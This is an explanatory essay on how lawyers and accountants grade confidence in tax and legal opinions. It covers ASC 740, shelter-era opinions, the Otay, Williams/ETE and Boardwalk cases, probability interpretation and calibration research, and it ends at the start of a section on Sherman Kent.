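Companies also use "more likely than not" when they prepare their accounts. The test is meant to stop them from reporting tax savings that they may have to give back. In the first of two steps under ASC 740, the American accounting standard for income taxes, the company decides whether a position has a greater than 50% chance of being right on its technical merits, assuming that the tax authority examines it and knows all the facts. If the chance is 50% or lower, the company records no benefit.

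If the position passes, the company records the largest amount of the benefit that it has a greater than 50% chance of keeping once the dispute is over. Suppose a company claims a research credit worth $10 million. It is confident that it qualifies for some credit, but the IRS may dispute how much of its spending counts. The company estimates the probability of each possible outcome and adds up the probabilities, starting with the largest amount.

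| Amount the company keeps | Probability | Probability of keeping at least this much |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 15% | 15% |
| $8 million | 20% | 35% |
| $6 million | 25% | 60% |
| $4 million | 20% | 80% |
| $2 million | 10% | 90% |
| Nothing | 10% | 100% |

The running total first passes 50% at $6 million, so the company records a benefit of $6 million and a liability for the other $4 million. The average outcome is lower, at $5.6 million.

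The difference can be much larger when the company will keep either all of the $10 million or none of it. Raising its estimated chance of keeping the money from 50% to 51% lets it record the whole amount instead of nothing, which increases its reported after-tax profit by $10 million.

The tax and accounting rules treat a position with a 45% chance of being upheld differently. On the usual figures, it has substantial authority, so the company can claim the benefit without disclosing the position on its return or risking the understatement penalty. But in its accounts, the company must treat the whole saving as money it may have to repay. The second accounting step also considers possible settlements with the tax authority, whereas a tax opinion normally assesses only the merits.

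### The shelter opinions of about 2000

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, accounting and law firms sold wealthy clients packaged transactions that produced large losses on paper. One well-known example was BLIPS, sold by the accounting firm KPMG. The packages usually included an opinion at "more likely than not" or higher, which clients expected to protect them from penalties. Lawyers supplied similar opinions to one client after another.

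These opinions depended on what clients said about themselves. Jack Townsend, a tax lawyer, writes in Federal Tax Procedure's *Tax Court Calls Out Yet Another Bullshit Tax Shelter But Relieves Taxpayer* (2026) that clients had to state that they were seeking a profit and not just a tax deduction. In most cases he saw, the statement was false, but clients knew they would not get the opinion without it. A lawyer could reason carefully from such a statement and reach a high confidence level for a transaction that had never taken place as described.

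The sanctions came years later. In 2005 KPMG admitted wrongdoing and agreed to pay $456 million to avoid prosecution. In 2007 the law firm Jenkens & Gilchrist closed after agreeing to pay the IRS $76 million. The same year, another law firm, Sidley Austin, paid $39.4 million over the work of a former partner, R. J. Ruble. He had written many of the BLIPS opinions and later went to prison. The prosecutions were for fraud, and inaccurate estimates of a position's chances would not have been a crime.

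Some clients paid penalties despite having high-confidence opinions. In 2004, a federal judge in Connecticut rejected about $106 million of losses claimed by the hedge fund Long-Term Capital and upheld penalties against it. The fund had "should" advice, but the judge did not accept that it had relied on that advice reasonably and in good faith.

### A lost deduction of $714 million

A more recent client with lower-level opinions did better. The brothers Albert and James Baldwin developed Otay Ranch, a large housing project near San Diego, through a partnership. They fell out, and in 2005 an arbitrator ordered them to divide the land. The accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) and the law firm Loeb & Loeb gave them tax advice on the separation, and the brothers followed EY's plan.

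The partnership had lawfully postponed tax on its land-sale profits while it still had roads and utilities to build. When it ended for tax purposes in 2012, it reported about $716 million of income, almost all of it postponed profit, and claimed a deduction of about $744 million, which offset the income. The deduction came from a 2007 restructuring that had raised the partnership's basis in its assets, meaning their cost for tax purposes. The IRS disallowed $713,759,615 of the deduction.

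Judge Weiler (2026), in *Otay Project LP v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, upheld the IRS because the partnership had calculated the basis adjustment incorrectly and, as a separate ground, because the transactions lacked economic substance. He called the transactions "a tax-driven sham" and found that outside advisers had contrived them to eliminate taxable gain.

The partnership had claimed more than twice the correct basis, which triggered a 40% penalty. The final tax bill depends on further calculations. If the partners owed tax on the whole disallowed amount at 35%, the top federal rate for individuals in 2012, they would owe about $250 million in tax and about $100 million in penalties.

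Weiler then cancelled all the penalties because the brothers had reasonable cause. They had lengthy written advice from EY, Loeb & Loeb and McKee Nelson, a law firm with a national reputation in partnership tax. He held that each document contained substantial authority for all its conclusions, and that the number of opinions and their detail counted against negligence. None of the firms had guaranteed that a court would agree. The IRS argued that the brothers had misled McKee Nelson by saying they had no plan to liquidate the partnership, but Weiler did not find that the statement was materially false when they made it.

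In Federal Tax Procedure, Townsend expresses surprise at this result. He had not read the opinions, but he found it hard to see how advisers had found substantial authority for deductions that the court thought had come out of thin air. The two halves of the ruling are consistent in principle, because a client can reasonably rely on advice that turns out to be wrong. Weiler's treatment of EY is harder to accept. He quoted earlier rulings that advice from people who promote or implement a transaction hardly counts as disinterested, but he did not explain why EY's advice qualified when EY had recommended the restructuring and then written opinions on it.

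Weiler also checked the opinions against substantial authority, a lower level than the "more likely than not" EY had given its conclusions, and found that they met it. That was enough for the defence, but it left open whether EY was justified in using the higher level. The loss alone does not settle that question, though failing on two independent grounds makes the position look less close.

Earlier the same month, the Tax Court accepted another reliance defence in *George v. Commissioner*. Federal Tax Procedure reports that the taxpayers had relied on alliantgroup, a major provider of advice on research credits. A client in the Baldwins' position would fare worse today. *Tax Court rejects basis play in Otay*, a commentary by the accounting firm RSM, notes that the 2010 penalty for transactions without economic substance would now apply to similar deals. The Baldwins avoided this penalty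 only because their transactions predated it.

### Accuracy or insurance

Ventry and Borden argue that the rules make tax advice more accurate because a lawyer who must gather the facts, examine the authorities and account for new information is less likely to reach a conclusion through bias or a wish to please the client. They compare this process to Bayesian reasoning, in which a person revises an initial probability as evidence arrives. They also argue that Congress and the Treasury have aligned the standards for advisers and taxpayers, so that the same careful work serves both.

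In *Tax Lawyers as Tax Insurance* (2019), law professor Heather Field describes tax opinions as a form of insurance. If a tax position fails, an opinion can shift part of the cost away from the client. When the opinion protects the client from a penalty, the government bears that cost. When the adviser was negligent, the client may recover some of the loss from the adviser. Viswanathan, in *Heather Field on Tax Lawyers as Tax Insurance*, calls the first use a shield and the second a sword. He adds that an adviser's fee might sensibly reflect the possible payout instead of the hours spent drafting.

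Advisers themselves provide only narrow cover, because a client gets nothing from the adviser when a careful opinion proves wrong. Field acknowledges this by calling the insurance incomplete. In the *Otay* case, the government absorbed the cost by losing a penalty that might have run to $100 million.

The two views are compatible, since one concerns how advisers work and the other concerns part of what clients pay for, but they diverge near a threshold. For a reportable transaction, an opinion at 51% supports the belief the client needs for a reasonable-cause defence, while an opinion at 45% does not. The client wants the higher figure and the adviser may want to keep the client, so both have a reason to raise a close estimate and neither gains from lowering it.

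Strict rules make this harder, because the adviser has to give reasons that another lawyer could criticize. The shelter opinions of about 2000 are weak evidence against Ventry and Borden, because the Treasury had not yet adopted the covered opinion rules. The *Otay* opinions are a better test, because EY and McKee Nelson wrote them in 2007 and 2008, when those rules were in force. The opinions were long and detailed, but the deduction still failed. The case shows that a court may treat length and detail as signs of care even when the conclusion is wrong, but one case cannot show whether the rules improved accuracy overall.

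Greater liability might make advisers more careful, but Wood LLP's *Liability for Tax Opinions* warns that a lawyer who worries about being sued may serve the client less well. Field leaves open whether compensating clients more generously would lead to cautious advice or encourage clients to take bigger risks, knowing that someone else might pay.

Clients can now also buy insurance for uncertain tax positions. Field (2024), in *Tax Enforcement by the Private Sector*, gives the example of a policy on whether a corporate spin-off is tax-free, and proposes that the government enlist these insurers to help enforce the law. Such a policy can pay out even if every adviser was careful, so the insurer has a direct financial interest in estimating the probability correctly. If it prices a 60% position as if it were 90%, it will lose money on average. An adviser who makes the same mistake in an opinion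 pays only if the client can prove negligence.

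## Confidence levels in closing opinions and lawyers' letters to auditors

Congress and the Treasury wrote most of the tax scale, but lawyers in other fields grade their conclusions without such rules. For example, a bank financing an office building may withhold the loan until the borrower's lawyer states in writing that a court would enforce the loan agreement. This formal statement is a closing opinion, which a lawyer delivers, often to the other side, as a condition of completing a transaction. The wording of closing opinions follows the custom of the lawyers who write and read them, and bar association committees record that custom in reports.

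### A scale that rests on custom

The strongest phrase in common use is "would", as in "a court would enforce the agreement". Fore (2019) writes in *A Court Would Likely (60-75%) Find* that a lawyer can use it when binding precedent settles the question or no reasonable argument supports the opposite answer. The weakest is "more likely than not", which suits questions where the authorities conflict, are unclear or don't quite address the point.

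Most closing opinions give only a conclusion. If the question is difficult, the lawyer may write a "reasoned" opinion, discussing the statutes and cases, applying them to the transaction and predicting how a court would probably rule. A "more likely than not" opinion takes this form.

Lawyers disagree about whether "should" is weaker than "would". A leading treatise on legal opinions and a 2007 report by a California bar committee treat the two words as equivalent, and Fore describes this as the modern trend. But a 2016 report on opinions in property finance noted that practitioners still differed.

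In tax opinions, "should" is clearly weaker than "will", and Fore finds that commentators mostly put it at 70–80%. Suppose a law firm delivers two opinions at the same closing. Its property partner writes that a court "should" enforce the mortgage, meaning she sees no reasonable argument against it. Its tax partner writes that the transaction "should" be tax-free, meaning he sees about a one-in-four chance that it is not. A lender who knew only one of these customs would misread the other opinion.

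Lawyers can also weaken "would" or "should" by adding "although the matter is not free from doubt". Fore quotes the treatise as calling it "an open question" how much this weakens the opinion. Some tax lawyers treat the phrase as a separate confidence level, but Rothman found no consistent practice. The phrase is literally true of almost every legal question, so readers learn something from it only if they know that lawyers usually leave it out.

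Most lawyers do not learn this scale as students. Fore collected the probability words that 16 legal writing guides recommend or use in their samples. "Probably" appeared in 13 of the guides and "should" in three. Neither "would" nor "more likely than not" was on his list. He concludes that, outside a few specialities, lawyers have no generally accepted meanings for such words.

### One word with two definitions

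Custom can also fail to settle what a word means when two professions use it. In March 1975 the US Financial Accounting Standards Board issued rules for uncertain losses, such as the cost of losing a lawsuit. A loss is "probable" if it is "likely to occur", "remote" if the chance is slight, and "reasonably possible" if the chance is in between. A company must deduct a probable loss from its income at once if it can reasonably estimate the amount. It need only describe a reasonably possible loss in a note to its accounts.

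Auditors who check these judgments need to know how strong each lawsuit is, and the company's lawyers are best placed to tell them. But lawyers have a duty of confidentiality. They also feared that an opponent could demand to see what they told the auditor, or use a pessimistic estimate in court as an admission.

The American Bar Association (ABA) approved a compromise in December 1975 and published it in 1976. The full text is in *AU Section 337C* from the PCAOB, the American regulator of company auditors. Under this policy, lawyers identify the lawsuits they are handling but normally predict the outcome only in the "relatively few clear cases" where a loss is either "probable" or "remote". A loss is "probable" only if it is "extremely doubtful that the client will prevail". It is "remote" if the client's chance of losing is slight, which normally means the client can confidently expect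 to win without a trial.

Neither profession attaches percentages to these words. Suppose "likely" means at least 70%, "slight" means below 10%, and a company faces a lawsuit that would cost it $10 million.

| Chance that the company loses | What the accounting rules require | What its lawyer tells the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Probable: deduct $10 million now | Loss is "probable" |
| 80% | Probable: deduct $10 million now | No prediction |
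| 40% | Reasonably possible: describe it in a note | No prediction |
| 5% | Remote: usually nothing | Loss is "remote", if the lawyer expects to win without a trial |

When the chance of loss is 80%, the company should already have recorded the loss, but its lawyer will not call it probable and will make no prediction, just as at 40%. Under the ABA's policy, readers should not infer from a missing prediction that the client will lose, and the accounting rules are similar. This protects companies with good defences, but it also means the auditor cannot use the lawyer's silence to distinguish a 40% chance of loss from an 80% chance.

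The definition also affects claims that nobody has made yet. A company asks its lawyer to tell the auditor about such a claim only if it has decided that someone will "probably" bring it, and the ABA expects the company to use the word as lawyers do. A company that sees an 80% chance of being sued could conclude that the claim is not probable enough to mention to its lawyer, even though the accounting rules might require the company to disclose it.

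The ABA knew about the mismatch. Its commentary quotes the accountants' definitions and notes that words such as "probable" mean different things in different contexts. The ABA also explained that it avoided numbers because most lawsuits have no record comparable to the thousands of past repairs from which a company can estimate its warranty costs. Fore accepts that legal predictions are subjective but argues that lawyers can still express them as percentages or ranges. This would not make the predictions more accurate, but readers would know what the lawyer meant.

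Wilson, Keller and colleagues (2020), in *The ABA Statement on Audit Responses*, report that the policy has never been substantively amended and remains the standard framework. They consider it a success because it gives auditors useful information while protecting clients' confidences. All six writers are current or former members of the ABA committee responsible for the policy. *The Accountable Attorney*, an article that proposes overhauling the process, calls it dysfunctional because accountants end up assessing lawsuits without understanding the legal issues.

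Both can be partly right. Lawyers usually state in their letters that they are following the ABA policy, so an experienced auditor can look up the policy's definition of "probable." This helps investors less, because they rely on the company's accounts but do not normally see the lawyer's letter. The policy bars the company from quoting the letter in the accounts without the lawyer's consent.

### A merger that depended on "should"

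A customary phrase can still have large consequences if a contract requires it. In September 2015 the pipeline company Energy Transfer Equity (ETE) agreed to buy a competitor, Williams. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Chancery Denies Williams' Request to Enjoin ETE from Terminating* (2016) puts the deal at $38 billion. Either company could back out if ETE's tax lawyers, Latham & Watkins, could not give an opinion that part of the transaction "should" be tax-free.

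The plan had two linked exchanges. In the first, a new company would take over Williams and transfer Williams's assets to ETE in return for partnership units. This exchange had to be tax-free. In the second, ETE would pay the new company about $6 billion in cash for a fixed number of the new company's shares, which were worth about that much when the parties signed. The cash would go to Williams's stockholders.

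Energy prices then fell, and ETE's units lost more than half their value. The shares were now worth $2–3 billion, so ETE would be overpaying by $3–4 billion. Latham had expected to give the opinion without difficulty, but in April 2016 it concluded that it could not, because the IRS might treat the overpayment as a disguised purchase of Williams's assets. By one estimate, the tax could have been about $1 billion.

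By then ETE badly wanted to escape the deal, and Williams sued, arguing that Latham was only serving its client. In *The Williams Companies, Inc. v. Energy Transfer Equity, L.P.*, Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock of the Delaware Court of Chancery (2016) treated "should" as a term of art in tax law for a level of confidence between "more likely than not" and "will". A Latham partner testified that a "should" opinion needs very good case law, and that any contrary authorities must be easy to distinguish.

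Six sets of advisers gave their views on whether the transaction met that standard.

| Adviser | Side | View |
|---|---|---|
| Professor Howard Abrams | Williams | Close to "will" |
| Cravath, Swaine & Moore | Williams | "Should", but not "will" |
| Gibson, Dunn & Crutcher | Williams | "Tough to get to a should" at first, later a "weak-should" |
| Latham & Watkins | ETE | "Should" at signing, but not after the price fell |
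| Morgan, Lewis & Bockius | ETE | Not "should", whatever the price |
| Professor Ethan Yale | ETE | Not "should", even at signing |

These specialists argued mostly about whether the transaction was strong enough for a "should" opinion, and much less about what "should" meant. Custom had largely settled the meaning, although Gibson Dunn still had to invent a level for a position that only just qualified. Custom did not make the advisers neutral. Everyone Williams retained eventually reached some form of "should", and everyone on ETE's side in the table refused to. The split was not quite complete, because a tax partner at another of ETE's law firms doubted parts of Latham's analysis.

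The contract made Latham's own judgment the condition, so Glasscock asked only whether Latham held its view in good faith, not which side was right about the tax. He was suspicious of the timing but found no evidence that ETE had told the firm what to conclude. Latham had spent more than 1,000 hours on the question, and changing its mind had embarrassed it publicly. Morgan Lewis had independently reached the same result for a different reason. On June 24, 2016, four days before the contract's deadline, Glasscock ruled that ETE could terminate if Latham held to its view.

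If the parties had named Cravath instead of Latham, Williams would have had its "should" opinion. They could also have required only a "more likely than not" opinion, which Latham might have been able to give, since a lawyer can doubt that a position is strong enough for "should" and still expect it to succeed.

Williams appealed and lost. According to Justia's *Williams Companies, Inc. v. Energy Transfer Equity, L.P.* (2017), the Delaware Supreme Court required ETE to show that any failure to help Latham reach the opinion had not contributed materially to the refusal, and held that ETE had done so. Chief Justice Strine dissented and, according to McCarter & English's *Williams Companies, Inc. v. Energy Transfer Equity, L.P., et al.*, objected to the "lenses" through which the lower court had viewed the evidence.

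### An opinion that worked backwards

In a second Delaware case, the client wanted its lawyers to give an opinion, whereas ETE had wanted its lawyers to withhold one. The conglomerate Loews controlled Boardwalk, a partnership that owned three gas pipelines and had outside investors. Federal regulators let such partnerships charge customers for a tax that many of their investors did not pay. In case that changed, the partnership agreement let Boardwalk's general partner, a Loews company, buy out the other investors. Before doing so, the general partner needed an acceptable legal opinion that Boardwalk's tax status had harmed, or was "reasonably likely" to harm, the maximum rates it could charge.

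In March 2018 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission proposed to end the tax allowance. Boardwalk's staff expected this to have little effect. Loews asked Michael Rosenwasser, a partner at Baker Botts who had drafted the buyout clause in 2005, for the opinion. A colleague who specialized in energy regulation pointed out that the proposal was not final and would probably not affect Boardwalk's rates, but Rosenwasser told Loews's general counsel, "we're already there".

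Justice Traynor (2025) describes the argument behind the opinion in *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP*. A pipeline's maximum rates depend on its costs, which include the tax allowance, so removing the allowance lowers the maximum rates.

Rosenwasser's argument made its conclusion look secure by leaving out most of what was uncertain, though each step sounds reasonable. Regulators cannot reset a rate by looking at one cost alone. They change rates only after someone brings a case, and Boardwalk's staff thought a case was unlikely for the most exposed pipeline. The commission had also not decided how to treat certain deferred taxes, and that decision could have pushed rates up.

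A second law firm advised that the general partner could reasonably accept the opinion, and the buyout went ahead in July. The day after the buyout, the commission issued an order under which its March proposals would not affect the rates. The investors sued.

In 2021 the Court of Chancery found that Baker Botts had not given the opinion in good faith. *The Latest Bandera Decision* (2026) recounts the court's holding that the lawyers had contrived the opinion to reach the result they wanted. They had relied on counterfactual assumptions and on assumptions that amounted to the legal conclusion itself. The court awarded the investors almost $700 million. The bad-faith finding concerned how the lawyers had reached their conclusion, so it did not depend on whether their forecast proved wrong.

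The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the award in 2022 without deciding whether the opinion was honest. The partnership agreement protected the general partner from damages when it relied on legal advice. In 2024 the Court of Chancery repeated its criticism of the opinion but dismissed the remaining claims, because it understood the 2022 ruling to mean that nobody had breached the agreement.

On December 10, 2025, the Supreme Court corrected that reading. It found support for the lower court's view of the opinion and endorsed the standard that a lawyer's opinion must be "fair and objective". The defendants had argued that the first opinion did not need to be in good faith once the second firm had called it acceptable. The majority rejected this as "an unacceptable end run around Williams". It also held that the same duty applies when an opinion affects people who are not the lawyer's clients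 and have no part in producing it, such as Boardwalk's outside investors.

The Delaware Supreme Court's order of January 20, 2026, in *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP* revived claims that Loews had wrongly interfered with the partnership agreement and that the buyout had unjustly enriched the Loews side. Two of the five justices thought the lower court had been right to dismiss the unjust enrichment claim. Both claims returned to the Court of Chancery, which must decide whether the investors will receive any money.

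## What a level's percentage means and whether it is ever checked

In both Delaware cases, the judges asked whether the lawyers had reached their conclusions honestly, not whether opinions at a given level prove right as often as the level implies. To check that, someone would first have to decide what the percentage refers to. If Baker gives the company's deduction a 40% chance of success, he does not mean that it will go to court a hundred times and succeed in forty. A court will probably never decide the question, and if one does, it will do so only once.

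### Beliefs and frequencies

In *Probably?* (2009), Sarah Lawsky describes two ways to read a tax adviser's percentage. On the frequentist reading, it is how often an event happens in the long run, out of all the times it could happen. On the subjectivist reading, it is how strongly the adviser believes that the event will happen. Lawsky argues for the subjectivist reading.

Tax practice involves both frequencies and degrees of belief. According to Shaviro (2013), in *Tax policy colloquium week 11*, the chance of an audit may be a true frequency, even if the taxpayer doesn't know it, because the IRS uses a formula to score returns. There is no such formula for a question that courts have never decided, so Shaviro suggests treating "60% likely to win" as betting odds. An expert who believes that estimate and doesn't mind risk should be equally willing to buy or sell, for $60, a ticket that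 pays $100 if the taxpayer wins. Shaviro would still trust a 60% estimate from the best tax lawyer in New York more than one from a student with a summer job preparing returns.

Rothman doubts that the numbers mean much. He gives several reasons why tax lawyers resist clients who ask for them. Numbers suggest more precision than the judgment has, and many lawyers think in qualitative terms. They also like to believe that their work differs from setting odds on racehorses. His most serious objection is that nobody can put a legal question through a large number of independent trials, so the concept of probability is "not very meaningful" here. (He then supplies a percentage for most of the levels anyway.)

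The objection works against the frequentist reading of a single opinion, but a reader can still test the adviser by pooling Baker's 70% answers to many different questions, as Mandel and Barnes pooled forecasts of one-off events.

The test needs many opinions. If Baker's 70% is accurate, he will usually win between four and nine of ten decided cases, which would not distinguish him from an adviser who is right half the time. Out of a hundred cases, he will usually win between 61 and 79. The opinions also have to address different questions. A firm that sold the same shelter opinion to a hundred clients made something close to one forecast, because a ruling against one client would probably defeat the rest.

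Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, agrees that lawyers' odds "reflect beliefs, not lotteries", but shows how to restate them as the share of experts who hold a view. In his example, a company can sell a business tax-free only if it transfers "substantially all" of its assets, and the law sets no percentage. He imagines asking many judges, regulators and lawyers for the lowest percentage that qualifies. Most answers fall between 50% and 70%, with a peak at 60%, and nearly all fall between 40% and 80%. The chance that a transfer qualifies is then the share of experts whose minimum it meets. A transfer of 60% of the assets has about an even chance, and one of 80% is almost certain to qualify. A survey could measure this kind of probability, but it would show only how far experts agree, and a court might disagree with most of them.

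If the percentage is a belief, its value depends on how the adviser formed it. Ventry and Borden see Bayesian reasoning in tax advice. To see how it would work, suppose Baker starts at 50%, and the IRS then publishes a ruling that helps the company. He thinks such a ruling had a 60% chance of appearing if his reading of the law is right and a 30% chance if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, his new estimate is (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3), or about 67%.

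All three inputs are Baker's own judgments, and Bayes' rule does not supply a starting estimate. Ventry and Borden think the Treasury's method of weighing authorities does. But when they asked an experienced tax lawyer and scholar what practitioners rely on most in grey areas, he patted his stomach and said, "It's all about the gut." They also cite the standard result that even a poor starting estimate moves towards the truth as evidence accumulates. That is little help to an adviser who has a fixed set of authorities and may never learn how the question would have been decided.

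A client may easily forget that the percentage is the adviser's belief. *Modeling Uncertainty in Tax Law* (Lawsky, 2013) distinguishes risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. A taxpayer who will be audited only if two dice both show six knows that the chance is 1 in 36. A taxpayer deciding whether to claim a doubtful deduction has to estimate the odds, like someone betting on a football match. People often dislike unknown odds. In an experiment Lawsky cites, low fines and vague information about audits led people to report almost as much income as high fines did. An adviser's confident percentage can make unknown odds look known, and Shaviro notes that this may encourage more aggressive tax planning.

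### The court that opinions assume

Lawsky defines a "correct" position, for penalty purposes, as one that a court would uphold. The court case is partly hypothetical, because opinions assume that the IRS raises the issue, misses nothing and does not settle.

In real disputes, an opinion is harder to score even after a judgment, because the client may fail to prove the facts it assumes. Suppose Clark gives a client an 80% chance of being right on the law, assuming certain facts, and the client has a 75% chance of proving those facts in court. If the client cannot win without them, the overall chance of winning is 60%. The client might lose because Clark misjudged the law, or only because a witness was unconvincing. Anyone scoring Clark's opinions fairly would leave out cases that clients lost on the facts, but would have to read each judgment to find them.

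### Several issues in one opinion

Many tax benefits depend on more than one legal conclusion. In the *Otay* case, the partnership could keep its deduction only if it had calculated the basis adjustment correctly and the transactions had economic substance. An adviser who gives a client a separate confidence level for each issue has not told the client how likely it is to keep the deduction.

*Another Confluence of Legal Interpretation and Fact Finding*, a 2019 post on the blog Federal Tax Procedure, cites Heather Field's 2017 article *Tax Opinions & Probability Theory*. In the post's example, one issue is barely more likely than not, at 51%, and a second issue that depends on the first is also at 51%. The chance of winning both is 0.51 × 0.51, or about 26%. Although each conclusion is "more likely than not", by many of the percentages given for opinion levels the combined position has only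 a reasonable basis. The chance of winning every issue in a longer chain is calculated the same way.

| Chance on each issue | Two issues | Three issues | Four issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| 75% | 56% | 42% | 32% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |

A client with three "should" conclusions at 75% each therefore has a 42% chance of being right on all three, which is "substantial authority" on the usual figures. To reach "more likely than not" on all the issues together, an adviser would need about 71% on each of two issues, or just over 79% on each of three.

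These figures assume either that the issues are unrelated or that each later percentage already takes the earlier wins as given. The chance of winning both issues equals the chance of winning the first multiplied by the chance of winning the second *if the first is won*. Schwartz and Sober apply this rule to civil trials in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings* (2017). A plaintiff may have to prove several elements, each to more than 50%, and two elements at 60% seem to give only 36% for the whole claim. Schwartz and Sober reply that most facts within a single claim bear on one another, so simple multiplication exaggerates the gap between the probability of each element and that of the whole claim.

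Tax issues can be connected in the same way. Suppose two issues both depend on one word in the statute, which the court has a 50% chance of reading broadly. The company has a 90% chance of winning each issue if the court reads the word broadly and a 30% chance if it reads it narrowly. Its chance of winning either issue alone is 60%, but its chance of winning both is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 45%. If the company wins the first issue, the court probably reads the word broadly, so the company's chance of winning the second rises to 75%.

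A reader who sees only the separate levels can't tell which calculation applies. With two issues at 51%, the chance of winning both could be anywhere from 2% to 51%. With three at 75%, the chance of winning all three could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. The chance is highest when the issues are won or lost together, and lowest when winning one makes it harder to win another, as might happen if a company had to call the same payment a loan on one issue and an investment on the other.

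Giving each argument its own level can also make a position look too weak. If the company needs only one of two unrelated arguments to succeed, and each has a 40% chance, it loses only if both fail. The chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so the position as a whole has a 64% chance of succeeding.

The old covered opinion rules dealt with part of this problem. Rothman explains that an opinion used to market a transaction had to reach "more likely than not" on every significant issue and overall. If one issue fell short, the adviser could not give an opinion on any part of the transaction. The general standard that replaced those rules does not expressly require an overall conclusion.

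A single issue can also be a problem if it has more than two possible answers. A payment might be ordinary income, a capital gain or a dividend. Rothman imagines an adviser who gives two of the answers a 30% chance each and the third 40%. The adviser may be sure which answer is most likely, yet cannot write a "more likely than not" opinion for any of them. Some practitioners would add an answer's chance to the chances of all answers more favorable to the taxpayer, as companies do when they decide how much of a tax benefit to record. Rothman objects that legal answers often can't be ranked this way, because the treatment that suits one partner may hurt another. Under the 2007 preparer rule, a preparer with this question risked a penalty for reporting any of the three answers, unless the return disclosed the position.

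### Whether advisers agree

Researchers testing judgments about unsettled law have no correct answers to check them against, so they have mostly measured how much people agree. In *Evidence on Judgment Involving the Determination of Substantial Authority*, Chang and McCarty (1988) asked 30 tax practitioners and 52 accounting students to judge whether positions had substantial authority. The study used a lens model, in which people judge many cases that differ in a few known features and researchers use statistics to estimate how much weight each person gives each feature.

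The method measures how much people agree with each other, whether they reach the same judgment when they see a case again, and whether they know which features of a case sway them. Chang and McCarty found that practitioners scored moderately high on all three measures and students scored lower. So the standard has some shared meaning, and training or experience seems to help people apply it consistently.

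In *A Note on Professionals' Judgments of Tax Authority*, Bain and Kilpatrick (1990) gave 130 short scenarios to 56 tax staff at one of the eight large accounting firms of the time. Each scenario had some support on both sides. The study examined how the staff ranked seven kinds of authority, how much they agreed and how stable their judgments were. Bain and Kilpatrick thought that only consensus could settle such questions, because there were no objective guidelines for the evaluation.

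But consensus is a poor substitute for outcomes. Colleagues at one firm share training and manuals, so they may make the same mistakes. Discussion can add to the problem. Carnes, Harwood and Sawyers (1996), in *A Comparison of Tax Professionals' Individual and Group Decisions When Resolving Ambiguous Tax Questions*, drew on earlier psychological research to predict that groups of tax professionals would move further in the direction their members already leaned. So a second partner who talks to the first before reviewing an opinion may add less independent evidence than the two signatures suggest.

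Raskolnikov describes a slower version of this across the whole profession. Lawyers who face a new and vague standard often converge on one interpretation, even when the government has said nothing, and their clients prefer interpretations that are cheaper to comply with. Over time, he argues, advisers become more certain and more lenient while the law stays just as vague. A survey taken at that point would find high agreement among advisers.

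Two studies have compared professionals' confidence with the facts, though neither tested tax opinions. *Accuracy and calibration in professional judgment* (Samelson and Jeffrey, 2000) tested how well tax accountants recalled tax rules and how sure they were of their answers. The accountants were overconfident, as auditors had been in earlier research. More experienced accountants were generally more accurate and better calibrated, but this relationship reversed among the most experienced. The researchers found no detectable link with postgraduate education. They could measure calibration directly because recall questions have right answers, but remembering a settled rule is a different task from predicting how a court will apply an unsettled one.

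Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, came closer to real legal forecasts. They asked 481 American lawyers with cases set for trial to name a minimum goal and say how confident they were of reaching it, then compared the forecasts with the results. The lawyers were overconfident overall, and those with more years of practice were no better calibrated, even though trial lawyers regularly learn how their cases end. Asking some of them to list reasons they might fail before stating their confidence did not improve their calibration. An advocate preparing for trial may be more hopeful than an adviser writing an opinion, so the size of the error may not carry over to tax opinions.

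### Why nobody keeps score

Circular 230 sets rules for how advisers reach a conclusion but does not require them to record how their past conclusions turned out. A firm that kept such a record would have few results to put in it, because the IRS never examines most returns, and a deduction that nobody questioned provides no evidence about its merits. Many disputes end in settlement. If a company keeps 60% of a deduction, both sides may have thought it had a 60% chance in court, or one of them may have wanted to avoid the cost of a trial.

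Results can also come too late for anyone to learn much from them. The Supreme Court settled Gaston Snow's question seven years after the firm gave its advice, and the firms in the *Otay* case waited almost two decades for a ruling.

Outsiders have even less evidence, because attorney–client privilege protects most opinions from disclosure. Caplin & Drysdale's *Mark Allison Comments on Tax Court Decision* describes a Tax Court holding that taxpayers lose this protection for a law firm's opinion letters if they try to avoid penalties by pleading good faith and their state of mind. An opinion is therefore most likely to become public when the IRS has challenged the position and sought a penalty, and the client has chosen to rely on the advice. Opinions collected from court records would include a much higher share of disputed positions than an adviser's files.

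Counting only the cases that reach judgment can give the wrong answer, even if all the opinions in those cases are public. Suppose a firm has written 1,000 "should" opinions at 70%, and that figure is right on average because half of the positions would win 90% of the time in court and the other half 50%. The IRS examines a tenth of each group, then drops or settles most of the cases it expects to lose.

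| | Stronger positions | Weaker positions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions written | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Positions examined | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Cases dropped or settled | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Cases decided by a court | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Cases the client wins | 9 | 15 | 24 |

The firm's clients win 24 of 40 cases, or 60%, so the firm looks overconfident. Now suppose that clients with weaker positions are the ones who back down, and that 30 stronger and 10 weaker cases go to judgment. The clients win 32 of 40, or 80%, and the same firm looks too cautious. To correct for this, a researcher would have to know how the IRS and the clients chose which cases to fight.

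Congress and the Treasury have therefore written much of the scale into law and regulations without checking how often positions at each level win. Even if an adviser follows every rule for reaching "more likely than not" and courts apply the phrase consistently, nobody knows whether positions at that level would win more than half the time, though they may well. The only available evidence about confidence comes from related tasks, and in both the accountants' recall and the trial lawyers' forecasts, the errors tended towards overconfidence.

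## How people interpret probability words, with and without a published scale

A well-calibrated adviser can still mislead a client. If his "likely" opinions succeed 70% of the time but the client takes "likely" to mean 90%, the client may accept a risk the adviser never meant to endorse. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, discovered how easily this happens after he and his colleagues warned in March 1951 that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility".

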